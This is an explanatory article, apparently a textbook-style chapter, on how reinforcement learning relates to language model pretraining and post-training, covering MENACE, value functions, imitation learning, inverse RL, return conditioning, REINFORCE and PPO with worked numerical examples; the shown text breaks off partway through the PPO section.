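# Large Pretrained Models and Reinforcement Learning: How the Two Are Related

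## How language models are trained and what reinforcement learning is

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing writing, then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Much of that adjustment uses rewards. The model produces a response. A person, a network that stands in for the person, or an automatic check scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to collect reward. The field is decades older than today's language models.

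Researchers disagree about how closely large pretrained models and reinforcement learning are related. Some of the disagreement is factual, and some is over terms from two fields that developed largely separately.

### Reinforcement learning

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines it in the opening chapter, *Introduction*, as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody shows the learner the right action, so it has to try actions to find out which ones bring reward. An action may also change rewards that arrive many steps later.

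Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show all the parts of reinforcement learning. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes, which learned the game. It had one box for each position it could face. Each box held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To play, an operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made the move of that colour. After the game the operator added beads to the boxes used, or removed some, depending on the result.

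In textbook terms, MENACE is the *agent*, the part that chooses. The *environment* is everything outside it: the board, the rules and the opponent. A *state* is a position in which it is MENACE's turn, an *action* is a move, and the *reward* is a number the environment returns after each action. Here the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move that leaves the game unfinished. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in a complete game is a *trajectory*.

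The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In MENACE, the beads determine the policy. If a box holds two green beads for the centre, one red for a corner and one blue for an edge, MENACE plays the centre with probability 0.5. MENACE learns only through changes in these proportions, so adding one green bead after a win raises that probability to 0.6.

The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward. Many problems shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

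Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a win on the machine's third move from now counts for 0.81. Noughts and crosses is so short that γ = 1 causes no problems, and the return is then the result of the game.

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Suppose that from some position MENACE, picking beads as usual, would win 60% of its games, draw 30% and lose 10%. The position has a value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the beads change, the value changes too, even though the board is the same. Value also separates good moves from pointless ones when neither earns an immediate reward. A move that sets up two threats at once earns no reward when MENACE makes it, but it leads to a position of high value.

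One result has to do for several moves, and somehow the learner must share it out. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described this *credit assignment* problem in 1961. MENACE has a blunt answer: every box from the game gets the same treatment, so a blunder in a game that MENACE happened to win earns a bead. A value function allows something finer. After each move that does not end the game, the learner shifts its estimate for the earlier position a little way towards its estimate for the later one:

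V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Suppose the earlier position has an estimated value of 0.5, the machine moves carelessly, and the opponent's reply leaves a position worth −0.8. With a step size α of 0.1, the estimate drops to 0.37 at the point in the game where things went wrong. *Introduction* calls the central role of value estimation arguably the most important lesson of six decades of research. However, some popular methods for language models, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), don't use a learned value function.

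MENACE also needs *exploration*, which means trying moves other than the one that has worked so far. If the operator left only the first winning colour in a box, MENACE would always play that move and never test a square that might be better. But trying other squares loses some games when the familiar move is already the best. MENACE explores because it draws beads at random, and it explores less as one colour comes to outnumber the rest.

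The purest form of *supervised learning* avoids this trouble. The learner gets a list of positions with the correct square marked on each, and the mark is the same whatever the learner would have played. A reward, by contrast, depends on the move the learner made, and it doesn't show whether another move would have done better. Textbooks call the marked square *instructive* feedback and the reward *evaluative* feedback. Much of the argument about language models is about which kind of feedback a given stage of training provides.

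Methods also differ in whose games they learn from. An *on-policy* method learns from games that the current policy has played. An *off-policy* method learns about one policy from games played by another, such as the policy set by last month's beads or that of a human expert. Those games need a correction because the other player chose moves with different frequencies. The usual correction divides the current policy's probability of each of the recorded player's moves by that player's own probability of it, then multiplies these ratios together to get a weight for the game. If the recorded player made two moves with probabilities 0.3 and 0.25, and the current policy would make them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the weight is 2 × 2 = 4, so the game counts four times. The opponent's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out. Long games are difficult because a product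 of many ratios can become enormous or shrink to almost zero. Weighting also can't make up for moves that the recorded player never tried.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Models are usually trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026). Labs collect ten to twenty times as much text as they end up using.

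The training task needs no human labels, because the right answer at each point is whatever token the writer in fact put next. The measure of error is the *cross-entropy* loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct token costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The loss for a passage is the sum over its tokens:

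L = −Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to reduce this sum. Confident mistakes add a lot to it. When a text could continue in several ways, the model gets the lowest average loss if its probabilities match how often writers choose each continuation, and a higher loss if it always puts all the probability on the most common one.

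This training alone produces a *base model*, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt that breaks off just before the name of the American president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, also names Bush, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

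### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Comparisons between a model and its training text, or between a model before and after reward training, need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The standard choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

Take the words "The coin came up", and suppose that only two continuations exist. Writers put "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. A model gives "heads" a probability of 0.9 and "tails" 0.1. With the writers first, the divergence is

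0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

With the model first, it is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

So the order changes the answer. People often speak of "KL distance", but as Lambert points out, it is not a true metric.

In the same example, the training loss, which is the model's average cross-entropy on these sentences, is 1.20. A perfect model would still score 0.69, because nobody can predict a fair coin. The difference, 0.51, is the divergence with the writers' distribution first. Pretraining cannot reduce the 0.69, so it can lower the loss only by lowering this divergence.

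Order matters because the formula averages over whichever distribution comes first. If the model in the example gives "heads" a probability of 1, the divergence with the writers first is infinite, because half of all writers use a word to which the model gives a probability of 0. With the model first, it is only 0.69, because the model has dropped half of what people write but still produces only what people often write. A model trained with the writers first therefore has to keep some probability on everything in the text. Reward training commonly includes a penalty that puts the model in training first and a frozen earlier copy of it, the *reference model*, second. This penalty stays fairly small when the model drops many of its old responses, but it is large when the model gives responses that the reference model would almost never give.

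### The usual order of training

The first stage is *pretraining* on trillions of tokens of general text. The second is *mid-training* on a smaller, more selective mixture with extra code, mathematics and instructions, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The third is *supervised fine-tuning*, which uses the same loss as pretraining on example answers. *Preference training* then moves the model towards responses that people prefer, often through a reward model, a network that predicts their judgements. The last stage is *training on verifiable rewards*, which uses an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the correct one or code passes a test. The openly documented Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI went through all five stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025)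 reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, work up to the finished base model took about 47 days, including a stage for longer documents, and everything afterwards took about nine. Other developers arrange the stages differently. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice for its R1 model, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), and the recipe in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) combines reward models and automatic checks in a single stage.

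### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a language model is a reinforcement learner may be asking whether its training method is reinforcement learning, whether the finished model learns from reward, or whether the finished model pursues reward.

Whether a language model is trained by reinforcement learning can depend on the stage of training. Pretraining gives instructive feedback, because the correct token is the same whatever the model would have written. Training on verifiable rewards scores the model's own attempts, which is a standard form of evaluative feedback. *Introduction* uses "reinforcement learning" for a kind of problem, a family of methods for solving it and the field that studies both, and it attributes many confusions to mixing up the problems and the methods. Even for training on verifiable rewards, someone can accept that a laboratory uses reinforcement learning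 algorithms and still doubt that answering a prompt is much like the problem they were invented for. Earlier pretraining does not by itself rule out calling this stage reinforcement learning, because the same chapter allows an agent to bring knowledge from earlier experience to a task, as long as it learns the rest through interaction.

Once a model's parameters stop changing after training, any learning from reward during use has to happen within the text the model is processing. For example, a user might mark several attempts right or wrong, and later attempts might improve.

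A system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily pursue reward, though textbook language can suggest that it does. When *Introduction* states that the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward", it is defining the problem that a designer poses, not reporting a finding about what goes on inside a trained system.

A system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily keep learning from rewards or pursue them. Suppose MENACE's operator runs it for a few hundred games, until it plays well, and then stops adding and removing beads. Reinforcement learning produced the machine, but it no longer learns from anything, and nobody would suppose that its matchboxes ever pursued beads. Conversely, a network trained only to predict transcripts of people competing for prize money has never received a reward, but it might still write out plans for winning the money,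 because the transcripts are full of them. The training code can show how developers trained a model, but someone has to run experiments on the model itself to find out what it learns from or pursues.

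## Pretraining as imitation of human text

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used *imitation learning* to train policies without rewards. The learner gets recordings of an expert at work and tries to act the same way. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, treats every recorded moment as a separate supervised example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Michie could have cloned a strong noughts-and-crosses player without having his machine play any games, by watching that player's games and adding a bead to the matching box for each move.

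Next-token prediction has the same form as imitation learning. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the writer as the expert. The environment only adds the chosen token to the end of the text. With cross-entropy as the loss, language-model training and behaviour cloning are the same procedure. This decision process lacks a reward, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as having clear states, actions and transitions but no obvious reward function.

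### The same gradient, with a reward that never varies

A *policy gradient* method raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how well they turned out. Its update is the average of

A(s, a) ∇ ln π(a|s), with a drawn from the model,

where π(a|s) is the model's probability of token a in context s, and ∇ gives the change in the parameters that raises the quantity after it fastest. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than a baseline. The update for imitation is the average of

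1 × ∇ ln π(a|s), with a drawn from the data.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) both describe supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient on samples the model didn't generate, with the advantage fixed at 1. Pretraining uses the same loss, so the description fits it too.

The resemblance to reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks. If the model wrote the tokens itself and every token earned a reward of 1, the average update would be zero. Raising one token's probability lowers the others, and these changes cancel exactly when averaged over the model's own samples. Because a constant reward carries no information, everything the model learns in imitation comes from the tokens being written by people rather than by the model.

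The imitation update can be rewritten as if the model had drawn the samples. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that the reward must then be 1/π(a|s) for the token in the data and 0 for every other token. If the model gives the token in the data a probability of 0.01, it will draw that token about once in a hundred tries, and a reward of 100 makes up for the rarity. *GFT* (2026) does the same for whole responses and calls the result a degenerate case of reinforcement learning, since only an exact copy of the example gets a reward. A model that gave each token of a 100-token example a probability of 0.5 would produce that copy about once in 10³⁰ attempts, but supervised training supplies the copy, so the model doesn't have to find it by sampling.

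In ordinary pretraining, the model never tries a continuation to see what follows, and nobody scores the text. Training updates the parameters to predict a faulty proof just as it does for a sound one. Richard Sutton's objection to language models starts from this lack of goals and consequences.

### Compounding error

A known weakness of cloning is that one error can lead to more. Recordings of a careful driver cover only the middle of the lane. If a car trained on them drifts towards the verge, it enters states the driver never visited, where its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

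Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of resulting mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the probability of a wrong action in the states that the expert visits, and T the number of steps. There are T chances to make a first mistake, and each may spoil up to T steps, so the bound on extra mistakes is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread. Doubling T raises the bound to 40, compared with 0.2 without spreading. Some problems do reach quadratic growth, including one in sequence prediction that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

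Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and then has the expert label each state the learner reached with the right action. It adds these labelled states to the data, retrains on everything and repeats. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and growth is linear in T. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, which makes growth quadratic and removes the advantage. DAgger uses no reward. Its feedback is still instructive, but it covers the states that the learner itself reaches.

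In text, u varies greatly. A clumsy adjective does almost no harm, while a dropped minus sign can ruin every later line of a calculation. Many continuations are also acceptable, so it is often unclear what counts as a mistake. Experiments on early language models gave mixed evidence about whether errors accumulate. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) gave models 100 tokens of shuffled or random text to continue and found that they still wrote passages of reasonable quality. Arora and colleagues measured how far GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia passages departed from those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the ideal writer. The total error grew almost quadratically over several hundred tokens. It was 39% higher than it would have been without accumulation when the model used ordinary sampling, and 61% higher when it always chose the likeliest token.

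Later theory explains why the quadratic bound need not apply. The bound starts from an error rate per step, but the cross-entropy summed over a passage is also the negative log-probability of the whole passage. Given enough data, minimising it brings the model's distribution over whole sequences close to the expert's. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the amount of data this takes need not depend on length. Their proof assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range, the model can represent the expert exactly, and the set of candidate policies does not become more complex as tasks lengthen. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance barely changed between 50 and 500 steps. A small transformer did get worse with length on a toy language task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer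 strings needing a more complicated policy.

No finite model can represent all the text on the internet exactly, so one of those conditions fails in practice. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies that case by comparing the trained model's error with that of the best model the architecture could represent. For any objective that adds up a loss per token, the worst-case ratio of the two errors grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. A different estimator avoids this growth in principle, but it is impractical to compute.

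In a more recent experiment, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of a model's own mistakes on its later answers. Models received a list of words with a number attached to each, then were given one word per turn and asked for the running total. The researchers edited the record of earlier answers to control how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a record with no errors but still less accurate after one with many. A model that imitates text would be expected to behave this way, since a page full of arithmetic errors usually continues with more of them. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward training may have caused the difference, but these models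 also do not see their reasoning from earlier turns, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Text has one advantage over driving. Sun (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* that the transitions are known exactly, so a developer can put a model into states produced by its own outputs as often as needed, without risking a crash. However, judges of what the model does in those states are scarce.

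### Finding a reward inside the model

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Many functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. A common way to narrow the choice is to assume that the expert picks better actions more often but not always, so that

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and α sets how random the choices are.

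A language model already has this shape. Its final layer gives each token a score, called a *logit*, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, proved that these logits, read as values of Q, solve a standard inverse reinforcement learning objective for the training text. The implied reward is

r(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′),

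where s′ is the text after adding the token and V is the value of a context, computed from its logits. When one adds up the rewards for a whole response, all the V terms cancel except the one for the prompt, which is the same for every response. The total therefore ranks responses by their log-probability. With α = 1, a response with probability 0.02 beats one with probability 0.01 by ln 2, or 0.69.

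The theorem is sound, but under its assumptions any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward, including one cloned from incompetent experts. The reward found in a base model measures how likely people are to write something, so a popular misconception can score higher than an obscure truth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the expert's true reward. The same assumptions also give the learner a bonus for randomness, and with that bonus the best policy for the implied reward is the original model. Training on this reward changes the model only if the bonus is weaker, and then it moves probability towards responses that were already likely.

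The implied reward can still be useful. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own implied reward and raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two responses, the implied reward scored 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best specially trained reward model in the comparison. That score came from an instruction-tuned model, so it can't be attributed to pretraining alone. However, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for high-probability text biases it towards trivial text. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) found that reward models built from a language model's own probabilities rely on superficial features of the wording and often generalise worse than models that compute the score separately.

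Full inverse reinforcement learning also considers the contexts each token leads to. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) rewrites one such method as the ordinary imitation loss plus a term that ties each token's log-probability to the change in value between one context and the next. Setting that term's weight to zero leaves only the imitation loss. In fine-tuning experiments on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, adding the term maintained or slightly improved task performance and kept outputs more varied than imitation alone did.

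*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) derives a different update, which raises the probability of the example response and lowers that of a response the model has just written. If the current model writes a new response at every step, the second part averages to zero, by the cancellation described earlier. The update is then the same as imitation on average, so any difference must come from reusing samples or from other practical details.

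### Asking for a high return

Prediction can also produce rewarded behaviour if the reward is part of the data. In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed *upside-down reinforcement learning*, in which the desired return is an input to the policy. *Decision Transformer*, a 2021 paper by Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues, applied the idea with a network like those used in language models. It turns each recorded trajectory into a repeating sequence of the return still to come, the state and the action, and the network learns to predict the actions. To use it, an operator enters a high return at the start and subtracts each reward from that return as it arrives. The method was competitive with a strong offline reinforcement learning algorithm on three of the four Atari games tested.

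Bayes' rule shows what the network learns:

π(a|s, G) ∝ π_data(a|s) × P(G|s, a).

A policy conditioned on a return G starts from how often the recorded players chose each action and gives more weight to the actions that were often followed by G. In noughts and crosses, where a win has a return of +1, conditioning on +1 favours the moves that were common in won games.

The formula also explains why the network can choose badly when returns depend on luck. Suppose a safe choice always pays 1, while a bet pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. Every recorded return of 5 followed a bet, so a network asked for a return of 5 will always bet. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Keiran Paster and colleagues, 2022) analyses this failure.

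Return-conditioned networks also struggle to combine parts of different trajectories. Suppose one recorded traveller went from home to the station and then got lost, while another went from school to the station and then to the beach. A method with a value function learns that the station is a good place to be, and so finds the way from home to the beach. A return-conditioned network has no example of anyone who left home and reached the beach, so asking for a high return gives it no reliable guidance for the first step. David Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed in 2022 that return conditioning needs stronger assumptions about the data and the environment than methods based on value functions do.

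In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues marked passages in the pretraining data as good or bad according to an automatic score, then put the "good" mark before the prompt when using the model. This reduced unwanted content by up to a factor of ten.

### One predictor, many characters

An ordinary prompt can work much like a return label. A prompt written like a grandmaster's commentary makes strong chess moves more likely, and one written like a beginner's diary makes weak moves more likely. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a base model is therefore closer to a set of physical laws under which many agents can exist than to an agent, and that those agents' aims are not the model's own. When a model predicts both sides of a chess game, for example, its objective is to predict the moves, not to win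 for White. Janus claimed more generally that a system whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill.

The way pretraining works is part of the case for viewing it as imitation. The text is fixed in advance, so a prediction cannot change what comes next, and the loss gives no credit for influencing the text. Sinha and colleagues' edited records are also consistent with this view.

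The essay's argument is weakest where it infers what the finished network is from the loss used to train it. The loss scores the probabilities the network assigns to human text, but it doesn't determine what computation produces them or how the network behaves on text it generates itself. Concluding that a model only simulates because its loss rewards prediction is the same mistake as concluding that a model wants reward because it was trained with one. Whether a model only simulates may also matter less once it has tools, since an email it sends while simulating a fraudster still reaches a real inbox. The essay explains most convincingly why one base model can show so many apparent aims, and it applies less to models that later training has pushed towards a single character.

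### Putting reward into pretraining

If pretraining is a policy gradient with a hidden reward, a developer can change the reward. Wu and colleagues replaced the usual 1/π for the correct token with

(1/π)^((1 − π)^β),

which gives back ordinary pretraining when β = 0. For a token with probability 0.5, the standard reward is 2. With β = −0.25 it is about 2.3, which concentrates probability on the writer's token, and with β = 0.5 it is about 1.6, which leaves the distribution flatter. They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens, gave some of them a further 100 billion tokens of mid-training, and finished with reinforcement learning on mathematics. One might expect a flatter distribution to help that last stage by encouraging exploration. In fact the more concentrated setting did better, in both a 4-billion-parameter model and a 10-billion-parameter one. All the contexts in pretraining still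 came from the data, so this is a reshaped form of imitation.

Other proposals have the model write text of its own. One reason, given in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), is that published text often contains a problem and its answer but leaves out the working. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), by Qingxiu Dong and colleagues, has the model write out some reasoning before each prediction and gives it a reward of 1 if the predicted token matches the text. Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, trained it on competition mathematics, and raised its accuracy on the hardest tokens from 20.4% to 23.8%.

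RLP, which Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia introduced later that year, pays for the improvement that the reasoning brings:

r = ln p(next token | context, reasoning) − ln p̄(next token | context),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Reasoning that raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.3 earns 1.10, and reasoning that lowers it to 0.05 earns −0.69. On a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, RLP raised the average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 42.8% to 61.3%.

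In both methods, the model samples its own reasoning, tries alternatives and gets a score, which doesn't happen in ordinary pretraining. The score still measures agreement with what a person wrote, so the reinforcement learning is used to improve imitation. Both methods also require a lot of computation, because they generate several pieces of reasoning for each token they score, whereas ordinary pretraining learns from every token of a passage in one pass. This helps explain why they start from models that have already had ordinary pretraining.

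Two methods from 2026 apply the reward elsewhere. One of them, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), applies it during mid-training. A teacher model first adds written thoughts to pretraining text, and the student learns by imitation from half of the resulting text. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to think before it predicts the next stretch of text, rather than just the next token.

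*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) applies reward training to P(y), the probability of an answer y without its question x, which is the kind of quantity that pretraining fits. Reward training normally alters P(y|x), the probability of the answer given the question. The updates to the two probabilities point in similar directions. Lowering the probability of wrong answers was especially effective, and models did best when this came first and ordinary reward training followed.

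## Generating text as a series of decisions, and the updates used to train it

Imitation needs states and actions but no reward. Training on reward also requires defining where an attempt starts, when it ends and what reward it receives. Researchers define these by treating either each token as a separate decision or the whole response as a single decision. This choice affects which algorithms make sense, and it is central to an argument that much of this training is reinforcement learning only in name.

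### Each token as an action

The standard formal model of a reinforcement learning problem is the *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) maps text generation onto this model roughly as follows.

| Decision process | Text generation |
|---|---|
| First state | The prompt |
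| Later states | The prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Transition | The chosen token joins the end of the text |
| Reward | Usually 0 until the response ends, then a score for all of it |

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 + 25, and the model writes "The sum is 42" and then the token that ends a response. If each word is one token, the model has taken five actions. The first four receive no reward and the fifth receives a reward of 1. The token the model chooses completely determines the next state, whereas the next position MENACE faces also depends on its opponent's move.

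Text generation is a simple decision process with an enormous number of possible outputs. The LLaMA models that Chaudhari and colleagues use as an example have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token responses. A learner that started with random choices would practically never earn a reward. A pretrained model sometimes does, because it already puts most of its probability on sensible text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) lists this head start among the differences from classical reinforcement learning, along with the number of actions involved. A conversation of several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 actions, while the best-known successes in games involved 250 to 3,000.

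### The whole response as one action

In a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the learner picks one of several arms, collects a reward and starts again. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner first sees information that affects which arm is best. For a language model, the prompt is the context and each possible response is an arm. *Back to Basics* (2024) justifies this simplification by pointing out that transitions are deterministic, meaning that after the prompt, the text changes only through the model's own choices.

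The token-level and bandit descriptions give a response the same probability. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. The token-level description also assigns a value to a half-written proof, and that value drops at the line where the proof goes wrong. The bandit description treats each complete response as a single arm, so it assigns values only to finished proofs.

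Any process with deterministic transitions and a single reward at the end can be turned into a bandit in this way. A route through a fixed maze becomes one action if the whole list of turns counts as one choice. The bandit description shows only that the learner never has to react to anything, and the order of the steps may still matter. Unlike the separate arms of an ordinary bandit, responses share the model's parameters and often their opening words. What the model learns from one response therefore carries over to others, and without that nobody could train a policy with 10⁴⁵ arms.

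Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* that when this bandit's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reward of 1 shows that the model has found a best possible arm. Evaluative feedback normally can't show this. A correct answer therefore works almost like a label in supervised learning, but a wrong answer doesn't, because a reward of 0 doesn't indicate what the model should have written.

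### Tools that become less necessary

Some reinforcement learning methods learn to predict how the environment will respond, so the learner can plan ahead. This is pointless for text generation on its own, because the developer already knows that each new token is added to the end of the text.

*Bootstrapping* means updating one value estimate from another, as when a careless move lowered MENACE's estimate from 0.5 to 0.37 before the game was over. It helps when results take a long time to arrive or depend heavily on luck. A response usually ends soon enough for the developer to wait for the score, and the only luck comes from the model's sampling. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that this relatively low variance makes many parts of more elaborate algorithms unnecessary.

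Discounting also loses its purpose. With γ = 0.99 and a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response, the return from the first token would be about 0.00004 times that reward. Training would give almost no weight to the opening of a long solution, although the opening may decide whether the rest succeeds. Lambert's *Lecture 3* gives γ = 1 as the typical setting.

### When the environment replies

These simplifications no longer hold once the model uses tools. When a model is fixing a bug, for example, it writes a command, a computer runs the tests, and the output is added to the text the model reads next. The model doesn't generate that output and often can't predict it. Deleting a file in the third step may also cause a failure in the twentieth.

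*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes single-response training as a degenerate decision process with one step and no discounting. For agents, it uses a *partially observable* process, in which the model sees only part of the true state. For instance, a coding model sees the files it has opened but not the rest of the computer. *Agent Lightning* (2025) counts everything the model writes in one call as one action, so a task with 30 calls has 30 actions, and the rule for what follows each one is usually unknown. The rule is also unknown in ordinary chat over several turns. Clay and colleagues limit their analysis to single responses because what follows each response in such a chat depends on what the human writes.

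The bandit description therefore suits a task like answering one mathematics question, but it leaves out most of what makes a long task with tools difficult.

### REINFORCE

The simplest way to train on reward is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The aim is to raise the average reward,

J = Σ π(y|x) R(y),

where the sum runs over every possible response y to the prompt x. Changing the parameters changes how often the model writes each response but not what the response is worth, so

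∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y|x).

No computer can add up 10⁴⁵ terms. A program could estimate the sum from samples if each term were multiplied by the probability of its response, and a rule of calculus supplies that factor. Since the derivative of ln π is the derivative of π divided by π, ∇π equals π ∇ ln π. Therefore

∇J = Σ π(y|x) R(y) ∇ ln π(y|x) = the average of R(y) ∇ ln π(y|x), with y drawn from the model.

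A program can now sample some responses, score them, multiply each score by ∇ ln π(y|x) for that response, and take the average. The reward function doesn't have to be differentiable, so the score can come from a person or a compiler. Because ln π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, the gradient of every token's log-probability is multiplied by the same score, R(y).

The derivation also works when the environment replies. The probability of a complete run then includes the probabilities of the replies. These don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, and the learner doesn't need to model its environment.

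REINFORCE usually subtracts a *baseline* from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of the right one as p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When p = 0.25, ∇ ln π is 0.75 for the right response and −0.25 for the wrong one.

| | Right response | Wrong response | Average update | Variance |
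|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 or 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| Same reward minus 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, because a constant reward, such as 1 for every token, has no effect on that average. The variance falls by more than half, so training needs fewer samples. The baseline also lets the model learn from wrong answers as well as right ones.

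### What PPO adds

Each REINFORCE step needs new responses, because the average is over responses from the current model. Generating them is slow, so proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes several steps on each batch of responses, typically two to four according to Lambert.

After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects each token by the ratio

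ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token).

It doesn't multiply the ratios together over the whole response, so they can't explode in the way that makes long off-policy games difficult. This makes the correction approximate, since it ignores changes in how often the model reaches each state. The approximation is reasonable only while the two policies are close, so PPO limits how far each token can profitably move:

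min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A],

where A is the advantage and *clip* holds ρ within the stated range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token with an old probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.12. If its advantage is negative, it stops below 0.08. The limit applies only in the direction the update wants. If other changes have pushed a good token down to 0.07, it still gets the full push back up.

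PPO also trains a *value function*, a second network that reads an unfinished response and predicts its final reward. Suppose a solution has four steps and the predictions before them are 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The answer turns out to be wrong and earns 0. The change in prediction at each step, counting the final 0, is

+0.1, −0.5, 0, −0.2.

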